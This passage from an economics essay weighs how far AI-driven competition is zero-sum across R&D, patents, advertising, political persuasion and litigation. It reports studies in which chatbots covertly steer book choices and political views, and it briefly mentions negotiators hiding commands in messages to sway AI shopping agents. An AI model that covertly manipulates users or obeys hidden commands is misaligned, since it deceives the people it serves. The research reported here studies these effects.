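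This depends on bakeries competing on price. If they all charged $6, as a monopolist would, together they would sell 4,000 loaves a day and earn $16,000 before fixed costs, however many bakeries there were. Sixteen bakeries would open if the fixed cost were $1,000, and about 180 if it were $88. Either way, fixed costs would use up nearly all of the $16,000, just as contestants in a Tullock contest spend as much as before when effort gets cheaper.

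Software is a good place to look for such effects. The analytics firm Appfigures counted 60% more app releases in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, though MacStories, which cites the figure in *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026), treats it with some caution. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers and found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%. The same developers produced only 30% more releases, according to a summary by the business school MIT Sloan. The study also found moderately more new apps across four major app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

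New apps can add value even when total usage stays the same, a pattern that looks like business stealing. People have limited time, so a better app may replace a worse one without raising total usage, and a specialised app can matter a lot to a few users. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between code and releases to human bottlenecks in the steps after coding, not to rivalry.

### Separating knowledge from rivalry

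Research is a harder test of the zero-sum view. A company that discovers a better migraine pill takes sales from the makers of older pills, but other firms, including ones that don't compete with it, can learn from the discovery. If this business stealing outweighed the learning, companies would do too much research, whereas economists usually suppose they do too little.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects by using the fact that firms with similar technology often sell different products. They measured technological closeness from the kinds of patents that two firms hold, and closeness in the product market from the industries in which the firms sell. Both measures run from 0 to 1. If the lists T₁ and T₂ give the share of each firm's patents in every technology class, their technological closeness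 is

T₁·T₂ / (|T₁| |T₂|)

Suppose a carmaker's patents are half for batteries and half for engines, while a phone maker's are half for batteries and half for screens. The top of the fraction is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the bottom is 0.5, so their technological closeness is 0.5. Their closeness in the product market is zero. If the carmaker has built up $100 million of research, this counts as $50 million of research that the phone maker can learn from and none that it has to compete with.

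Bloom and colleagues then compared firms' performance with the amount of research done by the firms close to them in each sense. They used changes in federal and state tax incentives to test whether that research caused the differences in performance. Knowledge spillovers clearly outweighed business stealing, and the social return to research was at least twice the private return.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015 and estimated the social return at 57.7% and the private return at 13.6%. Roughly, another $100 of research raised output across the economy by $58 a year and earned the firm that paid for it $14 a year. Sales taken from rivals are included in the $14 but not in the $58.

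These results still clearly show rivalry. When a firm's product-market rivals did more research, its market value fell and it produced fewer patents, but its productivity did not measurably change. One would expect this if the rivals took its customers without making it worse at production. Firms also seemed to respond by doing more research themselves, since a 10% increase in rivals' research went with a 5.4% increase in a firm's own research relative to its sales.

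The estimated benefit of technological neighbours' research to a firm's market value is less secure. It shrank by two-thirds when Lucking and colleagues used only the variation in research caused by tax changes. Part of the original association may therefore reflect good news for a whole technology, which would raise both research and share prices. The estimated benefit to productivity held up much better.

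Later studies disagree about the size of the gap between the two returns. Arqué-Castells and Spulber (2022), in *Measuring the Private and Social Returns to R&D*, note that firms also sell their knowledge, for instance through licences, and accounting for this narrows the gap from about 40 percentage points to 30. Adhami (2025), in *Quantifying Knowledge Spillovers Using Firm and Product Dynamics*, avoids patent data because manufacturing accounts for 64% of American patenting but only 10% of GDP. Adhami instead uses how often firms of different ages close. If inventors learn a lot from earlier inventions, new products improve quickly and replace old ones sooner. Adhami estimates a gap of 16 points, but assumes that business stealing and the benefits of variety exactly cancel, so the model can't be used to measure how strong business stealing is.

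Okumura (2026), in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation*, gets a much higher ratio, with a social return 6.24 times the private one. The method of Bloom and colleagues gives 2.62 for the same economy. The difference comes mainly from the private return. The older method credits the innovating firm with the full price of the output that its rivals lose. In Okumura's model, a firm gains almost nothing from selling a little more, because it has to lower its price on everything it already sells, which cancels the profit on the extra sales. Okumura also counts the gain or loss to the economy when workers move between firms, which the older method leaves out. Suppose a small firm invents a cheaper process, expands, and hires a worker away from a larger rival. The worker earns $100 a day at either firm but produces goods that sell for $110 at the small firm and $140 at the large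 one, which can charge a higher markup. The economy loses $30 a day from the move, and none of that loss falls on the small firm.

Okumura calculates that more than 90% of the research by firms with under 5% of their market would not cover its cost to society without knowledge spillovers. When spillovers are included, almost all research by patenting firms covers its cost to society.

Government research offers a partial check, since public laboratories do not usually try to take customers from anyone. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens link federal non-defence research to higher productivity across the whole private sector, a measure in which sales that one firm takes from another largely cancel out. They find social returns broadly in line with earlier estimates for private research.

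### Patent races and blocking

Particular research races can be wasteful even when average returns are high. Suppose a programme to develop a certain drug costs $35 million and has a 60% chance of success, whatever happens to other programmes. The first company to succeed gets a patent worth $100 million. With two programmes, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84%, and each company has a 42% chance of winning the patent. The second company therefore joins the race, because it expects to earn $42 million, which is more than the programme costs.

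If $100 million is the drug's whole value, the second programme adds only $24 million, less than it costs, so the race has one programme too many. The other $18 million of the second programme's expected reward is taken from the first company's. But if the drug is worth $500 million once patients and other researchers are included, the second programme adds $120 million. A third would add $48 million, more than it would cost, but the company running it could expect to earn only $31 million, so nobody starts it and the race has one programme too few.

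Firms also collect patents to use against each other. A company with a large portfolio can threaten to countersue any rival that sues it. But if two rivals both double their portfolios, neither is safer. In *The Patent Paradox Revisited* (2001), Bronwyn Hall and Rosemarie Ziedonis linked stronger American patent rights in the 1980s to "patent portfolio races" among chipmakers with expensive factories. The stronger rights also helped specialised chip designers enter the industry.

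Countersuing doesn't work against a firm that only holds patents, because it has no products that could infringe anyone else's. In *Patent Trolls* (2019), Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Scott Duke Kominers found little sign that such firms help research by giving small inventors a buyer for their patents. The firms tended to sue companies with a lot of cash, even when the cash came from a part of the business unrelated to the alleged infringement. Companies that settled or lost then innovated substantially less, and the researchers found no sign that much of the money reached the original inventors.

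### If research gets cheaper for everyone

AI could make both the discoveries and the duplication cheaper. Suppose it cuts every company's cost for the drug programme from $35 million to $10 million.

| Cost of a programme | Programmes started | Chance of success | Net gain if the drug is worth $100 million in all | Net gain if it is worth $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $35 million | 2 | 84% | $14 million | $350 million |
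| $10 million | 9 | over 99.9% | $10 million | $410 million |

Nine companies now join, and total spending rises from $70 million to $90 million. Cheaper research makes society slightly worse off without spillovers, but $60 million better off with large ones. Both cases involve waste, since two programmes would be best for the less valuable drug and four for the more valuable one.

Duplication would be worse if the companies' AI agents all ran on the same model and tried the same approaches, because the programmes would tend to fail together. It would be less severe if companies spent their savings on diseases that nobody could afford to study before.

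An earlier generation of AI appears to have raised productivity overall while taking some business from companies that didn't adopt it. In *AI and Productivity*, Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026) studied 2,600 American companies and the patents they filed between 2011 and 2021. Companies that adopted AI later filed more patents, and other inventors cited their patents more often, so the extra patents probably weren't trivial. The adopters' productivity rose by about 9% relative to other companies, but partly because productivity fell at the companies without AI, perhaps because they lost business. After subtracting those losses, Acharya and colleagues still estimate that AI added 0.61% to productivity across the economy in a typical year after adoption.

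Patent filings don't yet show a clear surge of AI-written applications, though AI can certainly write them. In Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta say that experienced attorneys often prefer AI drafts in blind tests. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO, 2026) counted a record 3.9 million patent applications worldwide in 2025, up 6%. But Digital Science's *U.S. Patent Applications Decrease Dramatically One Year After Reaching Record High* (2026) reports that US applications fell 9% that year, to their lowest level since 2019. Cheap drafting should have raised US filings too, although counts based on published applications would lag, since publication usually takes 18 months.

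Trademark applications are a stronger hint that companies are blocking rivals. American companies can apply for a name before they use it, and the share of applications that do this has grown over the past two years. In Law360's *AI, Bulk TM Apps Might Be Spurring Intent-To-Use Increase*, attorneys link the trend to AI tools and to lawyers who file many applications at once to see which succeed. Reserving a name without using it adds nothing to output and may stop another company from using that name.

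Turner's first premise was that a large share of paid work goes into deciding who gets what. The research evidence suggests that firms' motives are a poor guide to the size of that share. A chemist at a washing-powder company may be trying only to win customers from another brand, yet find an enzyme that food and drug companies can use. Lucking and colleagues estimate that such research is worth far more to society than to the company that pays for it. The same may not be true of lawyers' work in a later fight over the enzyme's patent, because other firms learn much less from it.

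## Advertising and persuasion

The washing-powder company that employs the chemist also employs a marketing executive, whose work Bootle considered almost purely distributive. According to WPP Media's *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026), global advertising revenue will reach $1.3 trillion in 2026, up 8.9% from 2025, not counting American political campaigns. That is about 1% of world GDP, which is roughly $125 trillion, and the highest share since at least 1999. This share excludes salespeople and companies' own marketing staff. One estimate that counts every kind of persuasion comes to a quarter of GDP.

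Axios' *Ad market reaches its highest share of GDP* (2026) points out that for decades, spending on advertising grew about as fast as GDP. A Tullock contest would produce this pattern if the prizes grew with the economy. The recent rise in advertising's share of GDP could mean that companies now compete harder for the same customers. But Axios mentions millions of small businesses that can now afford to advertise, and Chinese companies looking for buyers abroad. Some of their ads tell people about products they didn't know existed.

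The $1.3 trillion also doesn't measure waste. When bakeries bid against each other for the top slot on a search page, the extra money they pay is mostly a transfer, like the higher rent after a bidding war for the station lease. Some of it pays for free maps, email and news. Some also funds AI, since most of the companies that build the leading models sell advertising, according to WPP Media's *2026 Global Midyear Forecast* (2026). Advertising does use up copywriters' and engineers' time, computing power, and its audience's attention.

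### Why people respond to advertising

The economist Alfred Marshall distinguished constructive advertising, which tells people what exists and where to find it, from combative advertising, which repeats a message to win buyers from a rival. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) sorts later theories by whether they assume that advertising persuades people, informs them or makes the product more enjoyable. The theories predict different outcomes when all rivals get better at advertising.

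Persuasive advertising changes what people want. For example, a bakery might convince customers that its ordinary white loaf is special, so fewer of them leave when it raises the price. If a rival's advertisements improve equally, neither bakery wins customers from the other, but both may be able to charge more. If they do, better advertising hurts customers as well as wasting effort.

If advertising informs customers, equal improvements in competitors' advertising don't cancel out. A bakery that advertises a $3 loaf gives people a reason to leave one that charges $4, and when both advertise their prices, both have to keep them low. Customers also find bread they like with less searching.

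An advertisement that contains no facts can still signal quality. An expensive campaign for a bad loaf would lose money, because people would buy the loaf only once, so the expense suggests that the loaf is good. AI that lets anyone make a lavish film for $100 would ruin this signal. To convince customers, bakeries would have to buy something still expensive, such as a celebrity's endorsement. The savings would go back into signalling, as in Frankel and Kartik's model.

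Advertising can also complement a product, as when a well-known brand makes a coat more prestigious to wear. If every brand's advertising improves, everyone may enjoy their coats more. But prestige depends partly on ranking above others, and that part of the gain cancels out.

Bagwell concludes from the evidence that no single account holds in every market, so the answer has to come from studies of particular ones.

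### The cigarette advertising ban

On January 2, 1971, the United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio. If the commercials had only moved smokers from one brand to another, the companies could all have stopped running them without losing sales. The companies seem to have believed this. In 1969 an industry leader offered to withdraw the commercials early if Congress exempted the companies from antitrust law so that they could act together, since no company would have wanted to stop alone.

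The cigarette industry spent $80 million less on advertising in 1971 than in 1970, according to Doron's *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned*. Cigarette sales then rose by an average of 2.5% a year over the next five years.

The rise in sales doesn't prove that the commercials had no effect on total demand, because anti-smoking messages lost their free airtime at the same time. From 1968 to 1970, broadcasters that carried cigarette commercials had to give these messages free airtime worth about $50 million a year. That obligation ended when the commercials stopped. *Advertising bans* (Motta, 2011) cites a study which found that the anti-smoking messages had reduced smoking more than the commercials had increased it. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) provides better evidence. It models supply and demand and finds that advertising had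 no significant effect on demand for cigarettes before or after the ban.

The savings apparently didn't last. In *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, Qi (2011) found that advertising spending passed its old level within five years, whereas Doron described it as still well below the earlier average. In the published version of Qi's study, learning explains 26% of the rebound, and changes in how the companies competed over time explain the rest. The ban covered only two channels, so companies could compete in magazines and newspapers instead.

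The effect on profits is less clear. A stockbroker's report in 1968 estimated that a ban that year would have raised earnings per share by roughly 25% to more than 60%, depending on the company. Later studies of profits and share prices disagree about whether the companies gained. Any gain may have come partly at customers' expense. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, found that the ban reduced competition, and *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) reports that smokers became more likely to stay with their usual brand. Some of the advertising that had no net effect on total sales had apparently still helped brands compete with one another.

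### Paying for one's own name

Search advertising allows cleaner experiments, because a company can switch it off in some places and leave it on in others. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015), by Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, describes such experiments at eBay. The company had been paying for ads shown to people who searched for "eBay". When it stopped buying them on two search engines, 99.5% of the visits lost from the ads came through the free link to eBay on the same page instead.

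eBay then switched off its other Google search advertisements for 60 days in about 30% of American media markets. Sales hardly changed, and the researchers estimated that eBay had been losing 63 cents of every dollar it spent on these advertisements, though with a wide margin of error. The advertisements led people who had never or rarely used eBay to buy more, but had no such effect on regular customers, who accounted for most of the advertising spending. This fits the view that advertising informs people, since regular customers already knew what eBay sold.

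Advertising can be useless to the company that buys it even when rivals' advertising isn't cancelling it out. eBay could save money by stopping such advertising, whatever its rivals did. If AI helps companies measure what their advertisements achieve, they can cut this kind of waste without waiting for rivals to do the same, but they can't safely give up advertisements that protect them from rivals.

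Andrey Simonov, Chris Nosko and Justin Rao found the second kind in experiments with thousands of brands on Microsoft's search engine Bing, reported in *Competition and Crowd-Out for Brand Keywords in Sponsored Search* (2018). When no rival advertised on searches for a brand's name, the brand's own advertisement brought in only 1% to 4% more visits. When rivals did advertise, they took 1% to 5% of the brand's clicks if the brand's advertisement held the top slot, but 18% to 42% if the brand didn't advertise.

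When rivals bid on a brand's name in search advertising, the brand pays mainly to keep people who were already looking for it. If all brands stopped bidding on one another's names, most would keep nearly all their visitors, and the search company would lose the fees. A few customers would also lose out, because a rival's ad sometimes shows them a better or cheaper product.

### Eyeglasses, television and free services

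If advertising were only combative, a ban would save companies money without harming customers. In *The Effect of Advertising on the Price of Eyeglasses* (1972), Lee Benham found that in 1963 people paid an average of $33.04 for eyeglasses in American states that banned advertising them, about 25% more than the $26.34 people paid in states that didn't restrict it.

States differ in other ways, so the law may not explain the whole gap. But Motta cites similar results for eye examinations and for lawyers' fees, including a study of what Scottish solicitors charged for property transfers before and after they were allowed to advertise. Advertisements for such services often give prices. Cigarette and alcohol advertisements usually promote a brand's image, which Motta argues tends to raise prices. A ban on image advertising can therefore increase total sales by making the product cheaper, even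 if the advertisements had attracted some new customers.

Most television advertising for groceries and household goods barely affects sales. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (2021), Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman estimated the effect for 288 brands by comparing places near the borders between television markets, where similar shoppers see different amounts of advertising. For the median brand, 10% more advertising raised sales by about 0.1%. More than 80% of the brands would have made more money by advertising a little less.

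These results suggest that television advertising neither creates much new demand nor moves many customers between brands. A brand that gains almost no sales can't be taking many from its rivals. As at eBay, companies could apparently cut a lot of this spending even if their competitors didn't.

Viewers do get the programmes, though, and internet users get free services. In *"You Will"* (2021), Jeremy Greenwood, Yueyuan Ma and Mehmet Yorukoglu modelled an economy in which advertising tells people about prices and pays for free media. Digital advertising is better targeted than traditional advertising, so companies waste fewer ads on people who don't want the product. Greenwood and colleagues found that digital advertising raises welfare significantly in the United States, and that richer consumers pay a disproportionate share of the cost because they buy more of the advertised goods. However,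 the model assumes that advertising informs people, so it can't show how much advertising only cancels out competitors' advertising.

An experiment at Facebook suggests that the advertisements themselves do users little harm. For years the company has shown no advertisements to a small random group of users. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, asked people in this group and ordinary users how much they would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. The typical answer was about $32, and the two groups did not differ significantly. The comparison doesn't measure any harm from buying the wrong product or paying a higher price.

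Platforms that offer free services also spend part of their advertising money competing for people's time. Axios mentions AI recommendation systems that keep users on platforms longer. If an hour on one platform replaces an equally enjoyable hour on another, this spending is also part of a zero-sum contest, and the advertising money is not just a harmless transfer.

### Advertisements made by AI

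AI already writes advertisements that get more clicks. Daniel Jiang and colleagues at Meta (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model on data about which advertisements people had clicked. In a ten-week test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, people clicked on the new model's advertisements 6.7% more often than on those from an earlier model. The advertisers who used the new model gained, but a click on one bakery's advertisement may replace a click on another's. To find out whether AI creates new demand, researchers would also have to measure rivals' sales.

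*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) came closer to separating the two with a shopping experiment. In it, 2,012 regular ebook readers each chose one book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or an AI chatbot. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored" and promoted them in several ways. Readers who thought they had been steered could then say which books the system had favoured.

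| How the system promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Average accuracy in naming them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade readers | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade readers without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

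Every reader chose one book, so each extra choice of a sponsored book meant one fewer choice of an unsponsored one. Afterwards, readers could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The chatbot therefore changed which book people chose without making them more willing to give up money for it. It also did them no obvious harm, although some switched to the dollar after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored.

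Suppose five publishers each own a fifth of the catalogue. If only one pays the chatbot's owner for persuasion, its share of choices rises from about 20% to 61%. If all five pay for equally good persuasion, each should end up back at about 20%, having paid the fee. In a real shop, some of the chatbot's suggestions might lead people to buy a book when they would otherwise have bought none, and those extra sales would remain even if all five publishers paid.

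AI can also tailor each message to one person, but the evidence that this makes messages more persuasive is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only small effects. In political experiments, Argyle et al. (2025) found that neither tailoring nor conversation was much more persuasive than a single generic message.

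### Persuasion by AI

Political campaigns, lobbyists and charities also compete to persuade people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

AI is also more persuasive than human experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though they had chosen the topics and prepared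 for about eight hours.

The AI's advantage came from the number of checkable claims it made, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had since practised against it. True and false claims seemed about equally persuasive.

In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. As with Turner's gifted fundraiser, this skill might increase total giving or take donations from other charities. The experiment couldn't show which, because people could give to only one charity.

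These effects occur only if people have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

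The hidden messages failed partly because people seldom saw them. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. But people who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. The hidden messages also made people slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, so a company that tried this could lose customers.

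### When both sides have AI

In all of these experiments, each person heard only one side. Suppose two campaigns are fighting over a plan for night buses, and average support is 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, professional canvassers moved people by about 7 points and AI moved them by about 13. If both campaigns talk to everyone and the effects add up, support stays at 50 whether both use canvassers or both use AI. But if only one side switches from canvassers to AI, the other loses 6 points. Both campaigns would therefore pay for AI, though neither would gain from it.

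Some researchers use this cancellation deliberately. In the experiments described in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), they randomly assigned which side the chatbot argued so that the research would not shift opinion overall. But each voter heard only one side, and a voter who hears both may respond differently.

An opponent can expose false claims. People in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were very bad at noticing false claims, but nobody was there to point them out. If two opposing AI systems checked each other's facts, the side with the better case might gain, and voters would learn something useful. Voters might also stop listening to both. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to one AI, two opposing AIs or two opposing humans.

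The ban on cigarette commercials is a rare case in which opposing messages disappeared together, and smoking levels changed. Most of the commercials promoted one brand over another, while the anti-smoking messages all discouraged smoking itself. Opposing messages are most likely to cancel out when both sides try to persuade the same people on the same question.

Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If two campaigns know this, both will want to speak to voters shortly before they vote, and both will have to pay to persuade them again at the next election.

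If AI lets every campaign and company produce a hundred times as many arguments, people still won't have more time to read them. Campaigns and companies will compete harder for the same hours of attention, and whoever controls access to that attention can charge more. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon already receive 57.6% of advertising revenue outside China, up from 43.8% five years ago. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build persuasive AI could also gain power even if everyone has equal access to it, because they decide which positions it will argue for.

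AI agents that shop for people could loosen this limit, since an agent can read every bakery's advertisement in seconds. Repeating a slogan to it would achieve little, while a lower price or a better loaf might win the sale. But advertisers would then have reason to learn what sways the agents, as competitors in Vaccaro and colleagues' negotiation contest did when they hid commands in their messages.

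## Lawsuits and medical billing disputes

A judge has to read the arguments from both sides, which most voters and shoppers never do. If both sides argue better, the improvements are therefore more likely to cancel out in court than in an election or a shop.

Between 2010 and 2025, American households spent an average of about $105 billion a year on legal services, in 2017 dollars. Law firms took in an average of about $214 billion a year from business customers, across the years since 2000 with data. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, take both figures from official statistics. Together they equal about 1.6% of American GDP in 2017. This total excludes government lawyers and in-house lawyers at companies in other industries. The in-house lawyers made up 29% of privately employed lawyers in 2024.

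These totals include wills, house purchases and business deals as well as lawsuits, so they can't show how much is spent on disputes. Figures for particular kinds of lawsuit are more useful. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) cites a 2017 survey in which a patent case worth less than $1 million typically cost the two sides $1 million between them. In the simplest Tullock contest, two equal sides together spend only half the prize. But most disputes settle before the sides have run up the full cost of a case, and a patent owner may fight a small case to deter other companies, which makes the real prize larger than the sum in dispute.

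### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Curl and colleagues distinguish the inputs, outputs and outcomes of legal work, which people often lump together when they predict that legal services will get cheaper. Inputs are what goes into the work, such as lawyers' hours and software. Outputs are the documents it produces, such as contracts and briefs. Outcomes are what clients want, such as a settled dispute or a closed deal.

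Suppose a bakery sues its flour supplier for a refund. AI can cut the price of an output, such as a brief, but the outcome the bakery wants is the refund, which depends partly on whether its brief is better than the supplier's. If the supplier's lawyers use the same AI, the bakery may need three briefs to win a refund that used to take one. Lawyers who bill by the hour have little reason to resist the extra work. Curl and colleagues conclude that AI won't make outcomes cheaper by default, even if it makes every legal task cheaper.

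Business deals are less adversarial, but lawyers compete in them too, for instance over what a seller has to disclose. Merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 single-spaced pages between 1996 and 2016. The legal scholar John Coates thinks the extra pages deal with real new risks, while others point out that German contracts seem to work about as well with fewer words. Page counts can't show who is right, because a clause that prevents a dispute can be as long as one that only gives one side an advantage over the other.

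### Document discovery

Before an American trial, each side can demand documents from the other, a process called discovery. Discovery accounts for a third to a half of the cost of lawsuits that use it. The side that receives a demand pays to search its own files, decide which documents are relevant and which of those it may keep confidential, and hand over the others, even though this work helps its opponent.

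Both sides in a lawsuit can abuse discovery. The side requesting documents can make the other review far too many, and the side providing them can hide a damaging page among thousands of useless ones. Curl and colleagues mention lawyers who printed documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper to make the other side's reviewers feel sick.

Most lawsuits end in a settlement, and one side can get a better settlement by raising the other's legal costs. Suppose the bakery claims $100,000 and has an even chance of winning, and each side would spend $20,000 on a trial. The bakery should accept anything above $30,000 and the supplier should pay anything up to $70,000, so they might settle at the midpoint, $50,000. If the bakery demands ten years of emails and the supplier's costs rise to $40,000, the supplier should pay up to $90,000, and the midpoint rises to $60,000. The bakery gains $10,000 even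 if it learns nothing from the emails. If the supplier then doubles the bakery's costs by sending it a huge number of irrelevant files, the midpoint falls back to $50,000, but a trial would now cost the two sides $80,000 in total instead of $40,000.

Fortune 200 companies reported that their litigation costs, in cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees, rose 74% (about 40% after inflation), from an average of $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Costs rose even though computers should have made discovery cheaper, since searching emails is faster than opening boxes. A trade association of civil defence lawyers estimated that the parties exchanged more than a thousand pages for every page used at trial. Both figures come from people with an interest in limiting discovery, because large companies are often defendants and hold most of the documents.

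Curl and colleagues warn that there is too little evidence to say what digitisation did to costs. Companies would have written more emails even without lawsuits, so there was more to search. The figures are also totals per company, which can rise because a company faces more lawsuits. Nobody knows what the same cases would have cost on paper. Still, the history shows that a large fall in the cost of searching each document need not reduce the total bill.

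AI could make document review cheaper without reducing the total cost of discovery. Federal judges have to keep discovery in proportion to the needs of a case. If reviewing a document costs a tenth as much, a judge can allow ten times as many documents and still consider the cost proportionate.

### When only one side has a lawyer

To test whether opposing lawyers cancel each other out, researchers need cases where neither side has a lawyer. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) uses such cases from New Jersey, where arbitrators settled pay disputes between towns and their police officers and firefighters. Each side proposed a pay rise, and the arbitrator had to choose one of the two proposals. The data cover 814 cases from 1978 to 1995.

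Ashenfelter and colleagues compare these results with other researchers' data on three more kinds of dispute. In the table, "this side" means the side named in the first column.

| Result | Neither side has a lawyer | Only this side | Only the other side | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers who won pay disputes, New Jersey | 41% | 71% | 19% | 45% |
| Unions that won disputes over dismissals | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% |
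| Share of their claims that plaintiffs received, Pittsburgh | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% |
| Mothers who got custody, two California counties | 75% | 86% | 49% | 65% |

In New Jersey, having a lawyer made a big difference when the other side had none. When both sides had lawyers, employers won about as often as when neither did, and the difference between the two rates (41% and 45%) could easily be due to chance.

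Hiring a lawyer was also well worth the fee. After accounting for both sides' offers, Ashenfelter and colleagues estimate that a union's lawyer added 2.1 percentage points to the pay rise arbitrators favoured, and an employer's lawyer took off 2.5. A permanent 1% rise was worth $2,000 to $3,000 per officer in total, so a union with ten officers could gain at least $42,000 by paying a lawyer about $5,000. The employer had the same incentive, at a fee of up to $15,000. If both hired lawyers, they spent up to $20,000 between them and got roughly the same average result as if neither had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither competed.

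Both sides had lawyers in 30% of cases in 1978, and in 67% of cases between 1990 and 1995. In the early years, the employers' lawyers may have done something useful, because employers that hired them made offers closer to the union's. This effect had disappeared by 1984.

In Pittsburgh, arbitrators heard ordinary claims such as unpaid debts and injuries. Plaintiffs kept about 60% of their claim when neither side had a lawyer and about 43% when both did, assuming the plaintiff's lawyer took the usual third of the award. Defendants paid slightly more in awards when both sides had lawyers, on top of their own legal fees.

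None of these parties were assigned a lawyer at random, and lawyers may prefer clients with strong cases. In the custody data, a father who hires a lawyer may want custody more than one who doesn't. This objection is weaker for the pay disputes, because a lawyer could always strengthen a weak case by persuading the client to make a more reasonable offer. Randomised studies that offered lawyers to tenants and to young people accused of crimes also found that lawyers helped, though they didn't test what happens when the opponent gets one too.

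### Accuracy, deterrence and wills

A court can become more accurate without changing how often each side wins, so an unchanged win rate doesn't prove that the lawyers were useless. Suppose 100 tenants sue their landlords and 50 of them deserve to win. If the judge decides 70% of cases correctly, 35 deserving tenants and 15 undeserving ones win. If better lawyers on both sides raise this to 90%, tenants still win 50 cases, but 45 of the winners are deserving and only 5 are not.

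More accurate court rulings also change how landlords behave before anyone sues. At 70% accuracy, a landlord who breaks a lease loses 70% of the time, and one who honors it loses 30% of the time. If losing costs $1,000, breaking the lease adds $400 to the landlord's expected cost. At 90% accuracy, it adds $800. Tenants who never go to court benefit because their landlords behave better, and businesses can sign contracts with more confidence, but comparisons of win rates don't measure these benefits.

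Disputes over pay are unlikely to show this benefit, since no past event makes one side right. Ashenfelter and colleagues suggest that having a lawyer on each side may at least make the results less erratic, but they don't say whether this is worth the fees. Curl and colleagues are unsure whether better legal work helps courts enough to justify the expense and the extra work for judges.

The number of lawsuits is no guide either. Abramowicz points out in *Law's Cost Disease* (2025) that a country with few suits for breach of contract may have very clear contracts or courts that nobody can afford to use. AI that halved the cost of suing would do a lot of good in the second case but little in the first.

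Some legal work has no opponent. If AI helps everyone write a clear will, one family's benefit doesn't come at another's expense, and heirs have less to fight about. Curl and colleagues accept that their argument about adversarial work doesn't apply to this kind of estate planning.

### What AI has changed in court

Large numbers of people without lawyers have used AI to go to federal court. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, and 46 million entries in the court records, such as motions, replies, court orders and hearing dates. The table compares the years before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 with the period since.

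| | Before | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with at least one side unrepresented, share of all cases | 11% | 16.8% (2025) |
| Number of these cases per year | 23,210 | 41,490 (2025) |
| Entries per case in the first 180 days, unrepresented | 16.9 | 23.3 (mid-2025) |
| Entries per case in the first 180 days, all sides represented | 18.2 | 22.5 (mid-2025) |
| Unrepresented cases that judges dismissed, among those that ended within 180 days | 60% | 63% |
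| Unrepresented cases that settled, among the same group | 20% | 23% |

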